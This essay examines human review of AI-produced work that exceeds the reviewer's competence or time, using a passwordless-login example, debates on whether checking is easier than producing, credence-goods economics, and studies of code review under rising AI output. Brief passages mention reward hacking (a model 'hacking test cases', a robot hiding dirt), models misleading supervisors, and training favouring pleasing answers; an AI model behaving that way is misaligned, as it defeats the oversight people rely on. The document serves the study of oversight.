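# Reviewing AI work that is beyond the reviewer's own competence

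## What it means to review work above one's own level

People review work above their own level when they must accept or reject something they could not have made and cannot fully judge. Patients do this when they consent to an operation, and company directors do it when they sign the accounts. AI systems have made this an everyday task. Someone types a few sentences, receives a computer program, a market analysis or a research result, and must decide whether to rely on it. Software engineers face the same difficulty in code review, where they read a colleague's changes before the changes go into a product. The people who train AI systems face it too, because they have to judge output that may exceed their own skill. AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Most of the evidence from practice comes from software, and most of the proposed methods come from safety research.

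### A one-sentence request

Suppose a product manager at a small company asks an AI coding system to let customers log in with an emailed link instead of a password. The AI returns a working system. The manager types in an address, clicks the link that arrives by email and is logged in.

The link carries a token, a string of characters that the server generates for this one login. Whoever presents the token gets in, so the link is a temporary key to the account, and the way the code makes, keeps and retires tokens determines who else might get in. The manager wrote nothing about any of that. The AI had to make at least ten decisions alone:

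| Decision | What a poor choice allows | Could the manager judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| How long a link keeps working | Someone who finds an old email can log in | Yes |
| Whether a link works more than once | The same, even after the customer has used it | Yes |
| What the page replies when an address has no account | A stranger can find out who is a customer | Yes, once someone explains the attack |
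| How many links a visitor may request, and how many tokens a visitor may try, per hour | Flooded inboxes; guessing of tokens | In part |
| Whether the link works in a different browser from the one that requested it | Forged requests, sent through a customer's browser without the customer's intent | In part: the convenience, not the risk |
| How the server generates the token | An attacker can predict tokens | No |
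| How the server stores tokens | Anyone who copies the database can log in with the unused ones | No |
| How long the server takes to reply for known and unknown addresses | A stranger can time the replies and learn who is a customer, whatever the message | No |
| Where the server gets its own web address when it writes the link | An attacker can make the server email customers a link to the attacker's site | No |
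| Whether the login page passes its full address to other sites | The token leaks with the address | No |

Most of these rows follow the *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, free guidance from OWASP, a web security foundation. OWASP wrote it for password reset links, which work in nearly the same way. A chapter on passwordless login from the publisher Manning lists several of the same hazards for login links themselves. The row on browsers comes from Auth0, a company that sells login services and offers the convenience as a setting, with a warning about forged requests.

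The manager can reason about a link's lifetime as well as anyone. It should be longer than a minute, since some customers won't read their email until lunchtime, but it doesn't need to be a year. Professionals still get this wrong. *Web password recovery*, a 2018 paper, describes an experiment in which one retailer's reset link stayed valid for at least five months. The reply to an unknown address is harder to judge, because a considerate manager would tend to choose the wrong one. "We have no account under that address, would you like to sign up?" is good service, but it also lets a stranger find out who is a customer. OWASP recommends giving the same reply whether or not the address has an account.

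A login system can work and still lack limits on requests. *Building a Magic Link Passwordless Login in ColdFusion*, a programmer's tutorial, recommends limiting both requests for links and attempts to use them, but treats these limits as outside its scope. Code that closely followed such a tutorial would pass the manager's trial without any limits. The decisions also depend on one another. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires a cap on failed attempts for short-lived login codes sent over a second channel, such as a phone, when the code is shorter than 64 bits. Otherwise, an attacker could try possible codes until one worked. The manager therefore cannot say how many attempts are too many without knowing the token's length, which the table covers in another row.

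The manager's trial gives no information about the last five rows. For example, a server can store a token unchanged or as a hash, a scrambled version that lets the server recognise the token later but does not let a thief reconstruct it. The customer sees the same email and page either way.

The manager also chose to have login links sent by email, which may have been a bad decision. NIST forbids using email as the second channel for proving a user's identity. It writes its rules for federal agencies, and it exempts codes that confirm an email address or recover an account, so a small shop breaks no rule by emailing login links. But a reviewer who checked only whether the code did what the manager asked would never consider whether emailing the links was a good idea.

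### Two gaps with different remedies

The *specification* is what the human wrote down about the result they want, including any conditions it must meet. Here it is one sentence. If the manager had added that a link must stop working fifteen minutes after the server sends it, that would have been an *acceptance criterion*, a condition fixed before the work begins that the result must be shown to meet. *Delegation depth* is the number of consequential decisions the AI makes between the instruction and the finished result. This is a working term with no established measure, since the count depends on how finely one divides the decisions. But the login system, with a depth of ten or more, clearly involves more delegation than a request to turn a named button green.

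For half of the table, the manager faces a *competence gap*, meaning that the reviewer could not reliably tell good work from bad even with ample time. A security engineer who can judge every row might need two hours to review the same code. *Review capacity* is the amount of work that the available reviewers can check to a stated standard in a given time, so the engineer's would be four such systems in an eight-hour day. If the company's managers start to request ten a day, the engineer must either leave six unread or spend only 48 minutes on each. The engineer then faces a *volume gap*, meaning that the reviewer could judge the work but lacks the time.

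More hours, more engineers, smaller requests or a faster way to check each item all narrow a volume gap. None of them helps the manager judge token storage, and neither would more managers with the same knowledge. A competence gap calls for a different judge or a way to turn the question into one the manager can answer. For example, a test could try to log in with a stolen copy of the database and report whether it succeeded. Companies can easily choose the wrong remedy. A course in web security would not shorten the engineer's queue, and making the manager spend an hour on every change before approving it would not improve the verdict.

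The boundary between the gaps is not perfectly sharp, since a manager who studied security for two years could judge the whole table, and even this gap could be described as a lack of time. In practice, nobody studies for two years to review a login page. Unlike a volume gap, a competence gap may also go unnoticed by the reviewer. The engineer with six unread systems knows that they are unread, but the manager who saw the login work may not know that storage required any decisions.

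### Code review and training on human ratings

Programmers on a team rarely change the shared code directly. They submit a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, and a colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions, requests corrections, and then approves or rejects the proposal. Once the colleague approves it, the team can merge it into the product. The reviewer may now be a *review agent*, an AI system that inspects the change and reports problems. The *catch rate* of a human or AI reviewer is the share of the flaws in a change that the reviewer finds. In the login example, the AI would submit its work as a pull request, and somebody, perhaps the manager, would approve it.

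AI developers also use reviews of output to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and mark which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and training then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that developers can also use preferences generated by AI systems. A mistaken rating has wider effects than approving a flawed pull request for one product, because it makes the same kind of flaw more likely in whatever the model writes afterwards. If raters tried out login pages as the manager did, they would probably favour the friendly message about unknown addresses, and the model would learn to write it.

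### Where the idea comes from

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and on flight decks, long before language models, in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge saw two obstacles. First, the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. In a batch process, for example, it may mean knowing the path each variable should follow over time. Second, the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task", and if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough,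 it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

Both gaps already appear there in an early form. Bainbridge added that people who monitor a system lose the skills they no longer practise, so the first generation relies on its experience of manual control and later generations will have none. They also stop watching a system closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. This behaviour is generally called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The comparison with software is limited because a plant operator may have only seconds or minutes to react, whereas a pull request can wait, so the computer's speed leads to a backlog rather than a missed fault. One of Bainbridge's remedies was to have the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.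 This would work for code too, but people would lose much of the speed for which they use AI to write it.

The term scalable oversight comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where it refers to the problem of supervising a system when the designer can tell whether a result is good, or has a way to find out, but checking is too slow or expensive to do often enough. In the paper's example, designers want to reward an office-cleaning robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training run, so they use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on visible dirt may learn to push the mess under the rug. The manager's trial of the login page is a similar signal, because it is quick but misses whatever is out of sight. Amodei and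 colleagues hoped to make a small amount of careful judgement go further, for instance by showing the robot its true reward in only a tenth of the episodes and letting it learn which quick signals predict that reward in the rest.

Six years later the emphasis had moved from the cost of supervision to people's ability to supervise. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. They wanted supervision that stays reliable when a model has knowledge its supervisors lack, or even tries to mislead them, and they ran a first experiment in which non-experts questioned an unreliable chatbot. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both concerns, noting that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that some behaviour is too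 complex for people to evaluate well.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that the second strand has drawn attention away from the first. Discussions of scalable oversight usually picture an extremely powerful AI whose actions have properties too subtle for any human to grasp. Shlegeris regards another case as more central, in which AI systems take a great many actions and a person could eventually assess any one of them after a long investigation, but nobody can afford to investigate them all. Better methods would then improve the oversight gained from each hour of human time. If a developer spent a project's whole budget on examining the dangerous actions of a system only somewhat smarter than people, few would escape notice, but many might be missed in the few minutes that each action actually gets. He concedes that the distinction disappears for actions subtle enough to exhaust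 any budget. He also treats delayed verdicts as a separate problem from too few verdicts, since an AI agent that must wait for permission loses much of its usefulness.

Whether reviewers first run out of time or understanding depends on their expertise. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. That is plausible for the experts they have in mind, researchers at AI laboratories who could read the code if they had the time. It does not hold for the product manager, who lacked the expertise to review the output of even the first request.

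Figures from the AI laboratories suggest how much work there is to review. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that human review has become a bottleneck. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports that AI writes 75% or more of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. All of these figures are self-reported, and, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a human can supervise in this way without understanding the work.

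## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing 8,051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on means trying 22 primes that leave a remainder before reaching 83, which divides it exactly. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The difference in effort between finding and checking grows with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. A computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this. Cook applies the same reasoning to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less where an answer is far easier to verify than to produce.

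If all work were easier to check than to produce, the competence gap would matter much less. The product manager would still be unable to write a login system but could tell a good one from a bad one.

Computer scientists call the class of problems with this feature NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is such a question, and 83 is the evidence. Another class, P, contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, some answers are harder to find than to check.

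NP is weak evidence that checking is easier than producing for work in general, because a problem only gets into NP if its answers are easy to check. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes this objection and argues that people who cite NP can conclude only that checking is easier for problems whose answers are easy to check.

### Confirming a flaw and ruling one out

The definition of NP also guarantees an easily checked proof only for "yes" answers. If the question is whether a number is composite, a single factor proves a "yes", but confirming by division that 8,053 is prime means trying all 24 primes up to 89. Mathematicians have faster tests for primes, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis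 is Harder than Verification*, prove a version of the theorem for tools that check statements about programs. They also show that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking supplied ones. These results concern procedures that must work for every program. An engineer can often establish a great deal about one particular program, especially if its author wrote it to be easy to check.

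In the login example, if a report says that the server stores tokens unchanged, the engineer can confirm it in a minute by reading a particular line of code. Even the manager could confirm it by watching someone copy a test database and log in with a token from it. The claim that nobody can get into an account without receiving the email is much broader, because it covers every request that anyone could send, in any order, and every way of guessing or stealing a token. No single observation establishes it, and neither would a hundred successful logins. A reviewer needs only one serious flaw to reject the work, but approving it means making a claim about every case.

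### The dispute between Leike, Christiano and Wentworth

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), one of which was that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He called this "a very general principle that holds across many domains". He planned for AI systems to do much of the research on AI safety and for people to evaluate the results, so he needed the principle to hold for research as well as for arithmetic, and he said that it does. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a forum post, grants that he might be right but objects that alignment research is difficult to evaluate at present. Defenders of the plan have replied that if evaluation were no easier than production, people would also struggle to convince one another that a good human proposal was worth adopting, which shows why the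 principle would be useful but not that it is true.

In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discusses counterexamples to the principle that checking is easier than producing. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your own signature. A member of the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Leike argues that isolated exceptions matter less than whether the principle holds for the work people want to delegate, and he maintains that it holds for academic research.

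Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues from everyday experience that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts. Writing one is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts. Christiano replied that the example depends on borderline cases. Someone asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches, which is easy to check, and only a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need precise instruments. If he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back.

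Reviewers can use this reply, since they may reject work for being unclear without showing that it is wrong. But Christiano has also described a drawback of rejecting unclear work. Suppose an AI proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physical argument that nobody can follow. People can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up every design whose justification they can't understand.

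Wentworth thinks that sending work back helps less when the producer is looking for something that will fool the checker. He adds that reviewing papers seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error or every case of fraud. Christiano replies that nobody could write perfect papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching cheats. He thinks security is hard to verify mainly because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere, while a defender must watch everywhere. He proposes having AI systems search for flaws and people judge the reports, since a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, relies on this too. As evidence, Christiano cites results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. He found that laypeople could recognise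 the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

Wentworth was not persuaded, because people would rarely notice a counterexample they could not recognise. He pointed to jury trials, where one lawyer may correctly point out a flaw in the other's case and the jury still gets it wrong. Christiano replied that one could look for intermediate cases, in which recognising a problem takes one hour, ten or a hundred, and use fields where a test can settle the matter. This reply is strong for security flaws, because someone who claims to have found one can carry out the attack. It is weaker for a market analysis, where there may be nothing to demonstrate until the company has acted on it.

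*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of Wentworth's disagreement with Christiano about AI to whether verification is easy. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy", a stronger claim than that it is easier than producing them. When Wentworth assumes this too, delegating alignment research to AI makes sense to him. He rejects the assumption because buyers without expertise don't know which questions to ask. A novice can see that a program runs, but a good programmer also asks how easily someone else could understand it or change it later. People who outsource part of an app and receive a large piece of C code may be unable to tell whether it does what they want or has security holes. Machine-checked proofs could help, but stating the requirements precisely enough can take as much work as writing the code. Wentworth also thinks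 that if verification were easy, the world would have far fewer easy improvements left to make. Critics replied that the original claim was only that verifying is easier than producing. They argued that a buyer may miss defects in a refrigerator, but designing a better one is still harder than noticing them.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Suppose the security engineer would need twenty hours to write the login system and two to review it. The comparative claim holds, and reviewing instead of writing saves the engineer eighteen hours. The claim also holds for the manager, who would find writing a login system even harder than judging one, but this doesn't help because the manager can't judge token storage either. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has shown that, for a problem with a definite answer, checking need never be harder than solving, because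 the checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem again. But only a reviewer who could have done the work has that option. The comparative claim therefore gives reason to hope that a volume gap can be closed, but closing a competence gap depends on whether checking is easy enough for the particular reviewer.

The claim that checking is easier than producing is more reliable under two further conditions. The first is that the reviewer can get feedback from the real world, for example by running code instead of only reading it. Leike himself has called it an open question how much easier evaluation is without such feedback. The second is that the producer has not learned to satisfy the check without doing the work. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike remains optimistic but notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a habit of "hacking test cases". A passing test is usually quick to confirm,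 but it is weak evidence of a correct solution if the system has found a way to pass without solving the problem.

### Credence goods

Economists have studied buyers in the manager's position since the 1970s. Buyers can inspect clothes before paying for them, and they can judge a wine by drinking it. But they may be unable to judge the quality of some services, such as car repairs and medical treatment, even afterwards. Darby and Karni named these credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter include software among their main examples in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011).

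*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways for a seller to exploit such a buyer. The seller can do too little to solve the problem (undertreatment), do more than the problem needs (overtreatment), or bill for work that never happened (overcharging). The paper opens with the common advice to ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk. The old part shows that the mechanic changed something, and a customer who knows about cars can also see whether that part was broken.

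An AI system can produce versions of all three without any intention to cheat. Unhashed tokens are undertreatment. A login system far more elaborate than a small shop needs is overtreatment, and it also gives the reviewer more to read. A report of tests that the system never ran resembles overcharging. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes the usual case, in which customers can tell afterwards whether the service solved their problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. The manager is worse off than the driver, who notices if the car still won't start, because the manager can't see how the server stores tokens. Dulleck and colleagues mention a second definition of credence goods that fits the manager's situation better. It covers goods such as organic food, where buyers know what they want but can't observe whether they got it.

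Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This suggests that knowledge protects patients from unnecessary treatment, although doctors' families may differ in other ways. According to their model, sellers should behave honestly if the buyer can verify what they did or if they are liable for insufficient work. This assumes that customers are alike and that having one expert diagnose and treat the problem is much cheaper than using two.

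Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 participants, who traded as buyers and sellers under sixteen sets of rules. The rules varied liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Liability greatly affected how well the market worked, but verifiability had little or no effect, contrary to the theory. Reputation also had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often provided too little. For the manager, seeing every changed line of code is a form of verifiability, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that this alone would help. The experiment is weaker evidence about legal remedies for bad code, because its liability rule made it impossible for sellers to provide insufficient work, whereas a real contractor's guarantee is useful only if someone discovers the flaw.

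### Judging the expert instead of the work

A buyer who can't judge the work may still be able to judge whoever did it. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions of their own that could settle the matter. It asks whether the novice can have good reason to trust one more than the other without becoming an expert, and examines five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

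Experts' arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't assess. But the novice might notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. Fluency is even weaker evidence of expertise in a language model, which can write a polished defence of nearly anything in seconds.

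Agreement from other experts adds weight only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman compares how likely an expert is to hold an opinion if it is true with how likely the expert is to hold it if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review agent approves 90% of sound programs and 30% of flawed ones. Its approval is three times as likely for a sound program as for a flawed one, so a manager who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second agent with the same rates and independent errors would triple the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second agent approves 95% of the programs the first approves, whether they are sound or flawed, its approval doesn't change the odds, and the manager should stay at 75%.

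In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic still holds wherever a second opinion is equally likely to follow the first whether the first is right or wrong. It is hard to know how close AI systems come to meeting that condition. A second opinion on code takes a few minutes, whereas Chiu and Karni note that a second medical diagnosis can require another invasive procedure. But two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

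Goldman treats appraisals and credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts certify trainees who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. A high score means the system often succeeded on those tasks, but a system that usually writes good code may still have stored these tokens badly.

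Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system's developer has a commercial interest in the system's reputation, even though the system itself earns no fees, and training on human ratings can favour pleasing answers over accurate ones. The system's assurance that its code is secure is therefore weak evidence. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to detect, because the experts a novice would consult share it.

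Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can use them because an esoteric statement can later become one that anyone can check. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right probably knows something that others don't. In one way this works better for AI than for people, since a tester can give a system thousands of old tasks with known results, which nobody could do with a surgeon. But developers replace their models often, and the new model may not share the old one's strengths. A track record also includes only the failures that someone noticed. Fifty earlier login systems without a complaint are weak evidence that tokens are stored safely, unless someone tried to break into those systems.

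Goldman calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". A more recent critic is less hopeful and argues that it takes expertise to apply signs like these well enough to escape scepticism. For AI systems, the track record is the most useful sign, but it supports trust in the system across many tasks more than trust in any single result.

### Sorting the parts of a result

A reviewer can apply these distinctions to each property that a result needs, rather than to the result as a whole. Anyone can test whether a chair holds their weight by sitting on it, but that won't reveal whether the varnish is toxic. Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. For each property, the reviewer can ask what observation would show whether the result has it, who could make that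 observation, and when.

| Group | How to recognise it | Examples from the login system | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short check | The reviewer can make the deciding observation now | Whether a used link works again; what the page replies to an unknown address | Make the observation |
| Expert judgement | The deciding observation takes knowledge the reviewer lacks | How the server generates and stores tokens; where it gets its own web address | Ask an expert, or ask for a demonstration |
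| Visible only later | Nobody can settle it from the result alone | Whether customers like the links; how often thieves get in through customers' email | Decide what to watch for, and limit the harm until then |

The manager can request a link, log in, log out and click the link again. If it still works, there is a flaw. If it doesn't, that is good evidence that used links stop working, but not proof for every link or under other conditions. The manager can check the reply to an unknown address just as easily, but only after someone has explained which reply is safe.

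How easy a property is to check can change. If someone logs in using a stolen database, the manager can quickly confirm that token storage is flawed. If the attempt fails, the manager still needs an expert to judge whether it was a serious one. Other properties become easier to check with time, as in Goldman's eclipse example, although some security flaws never come to light.

The reviewer can only sort the properties they know about. One remedy is to ask the AI to list every consequential decision it made and have someone with more expertise add to the list. The reviewer can then look into each entry, but confirming that the list is complete would require going through all of the work.

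## Comparing the work delegated with the review available

The security engineer can judge every decision in the login system, so whether the engineer can keep up with the company's requests is mostly a matter of arithmetic. The daily work of reviewing is roughly:

*review load = changes per day × unspecified decisions per change × minutes per decision*

The middle factor is the delegation depth, the number of decisions in each request. The engineer needs two hours to review a login system with ten such decisions, or twelve minutes for each. If the company's usual change contains four decisions, the engineer needs 48 minutes per change and can review ten in an eight-hour day. If the managers start to send twenty larger changes a day, each with eight decisions, the load becomes 20 × 8 × 12 = 1,920 minutes, or 32 hours a day. The first two factors have each doubled, so the load has quadrupled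 and the company needs four engineers. If it had planned by the number of requests alone, it would have had only two.

Nobody can count the decisions exactly, but a team can estimate the review time needed per change by picking some recent changes at random, reviewing them to the standard it wants and timing the work. Ordinary records of review times are a worse guide because reviewers who have fallen behind spend less time on each change, so the load would seem to shrink as the reviewing got worse.

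The formula treats decisions as separate, but some depend on each other. The right cap on login attempts depends on the length of the token, for example, so a change with eight decisions may take more than twice as long to review as one with four. A reviewer also spends no time on a decision they never notice. And the formula can reveal a volume gap but not a competence gap, because the product manager couldn't judge token storage even with unlimited time.

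### A queue with one reviewer

An engineer who can review ten changes a day and receives eight seems to have time to spare. But changes don't arrive at even intervals, and some take much longer than others. The simplest standard model of such a queue, M/M/1, has one reviewer, random arrivals and random review times. If the reviewer can complete μ changes a day and λ arrive, the mean time from submission to completed review is 1/(μ − λ) days, provided that λ is smaller than μ. With μ at 10, the results are:

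| Arrivals per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to completed review | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

When eight changes arrive a day, a review that takes 48 minutes of work comes back after half a day on average. At nine and a half changes a day, the average rises to two days. If changes came at equal intervals and each review took exactly 48 minutes, none would wait. Changes wait because the engineer can't use the idle hours of a quiet morning to review what arrives in a busy afternoon.

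If deeper delegation doubles the time per change, capacity falls to five a day. If eight changes still arrive each day, the backlog grows by three a day. The formula for the mean time no longer applies, because the delay keeps rising instead of settling around an average. After twenty working days, sixty changes are waiting, which is twelve days' work. A second engineer would bring capacity back to ten a day, and once the two had cleared the backlog, the mean time would settle at a little over half a day.

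The model assumes that changes arrive independently at a constant average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than average and a few are much longer. If every review took exactly 48 minutes, the mean time would be 0.3 days with eight arrivals a day and about one day with 9.5. Delays would be longer if AI agents submitted work in batches.

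The model also assumes that the reviewer takes changes in order and finishes each in one pass. If the engineer sends back a fifth of the changes at every review, and each revision needs a full new review, eight new changes a day produce ten reviews a day. That uses the engineer's entire capacity, and the queue grows without limit. Few engineers review all day. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), the median respondent reviewed for six to ten hours a week, enough for about eight to twelve changes at 48 minutes each.

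The least realistic assumption is that the engineer reviews just as carefully no matter how long the queue gets. In practice, people can shorten a queue by reading less of each change or by merging some changes unread.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on what engineers could spend on the tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

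To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers took the change in each developer's output after they began using it and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and then kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026, which is less than the raw doubling. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools, and two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave smaller and statistically weak effects. This uncertainty makes little difference to the reviewers, because they had to deal with the whole increase whatever caused it.

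Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Lines are a poor measure of decisions, and AI may write more verbose code, but nothing here suggests that delegation depth fell.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 and to the 310 that had taken their place by April 2026:

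| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes people commented on therefore rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled, as one would expect if each person can do only a limited amount of careful reviewing. However, silence is weak evidence of carelessness, since a reviewer may read every line and find nothing to say. Review agents also covered much of what people did not, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

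Someone tracking only merge times could have missed this shift. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell because more pull requests bypassed the slower human review. For pull requests on which a person commented, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and remained around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. A team that wants to know whether its reviewers are keeping up should therefore track the share of changes that people examine closely as well as the waiting time.

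Reviewers may also have spent more time on each decision. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, after allowing for size. But that time includes waiting, and the labelled changes may have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure. He and colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable place for AI, so other companies may see smaller gains in output and less strain on reviewers.

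### Evidence from GitHub

A rise in code need not produce an equal rise in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It covered three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, and used a matched event study, which compares people around the time they adopt a tool with similar people who have not adopted it. MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), reports increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in releases, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Slow review could explain the difference, but so could slow testing, a shortage of ideas worth releasing, or extra code of little value. Counts of code and releases can't separate these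 causes.

Bodkin and colleagues measured code review in 2,135 public repositories, or code collections, belonging to 224 organisations that do AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more lines of code per quarter in the later period than in the earlier one. By then, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI use, such as a signature added by a coding tool. The true share is higher, because many ways of using AI leave no trace.

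Review held up well overall but fell among a small group of high-volume accounts. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use throughout the period. The rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by active contributors instead of pull requests. The high-volume group consisted of 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the share of their changes that a person reviewed fell from about half to about a fifth. The fall was smaller in projects that were active throughout. The researchers selected these accounts by volume alone, so the result can't be attributed to AI, although automation is a likely reason for such high volumes.

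Review comments declined almost everywhere. In early 2024, people wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.44 on changes with detected AI use and 1.82 on changes without detected AI use. Undetected AI use may account for some of the decline on the latter. But a shared review queue could also produce this pattern, because a reviewer with too many AI changes to read has less time for other changes.

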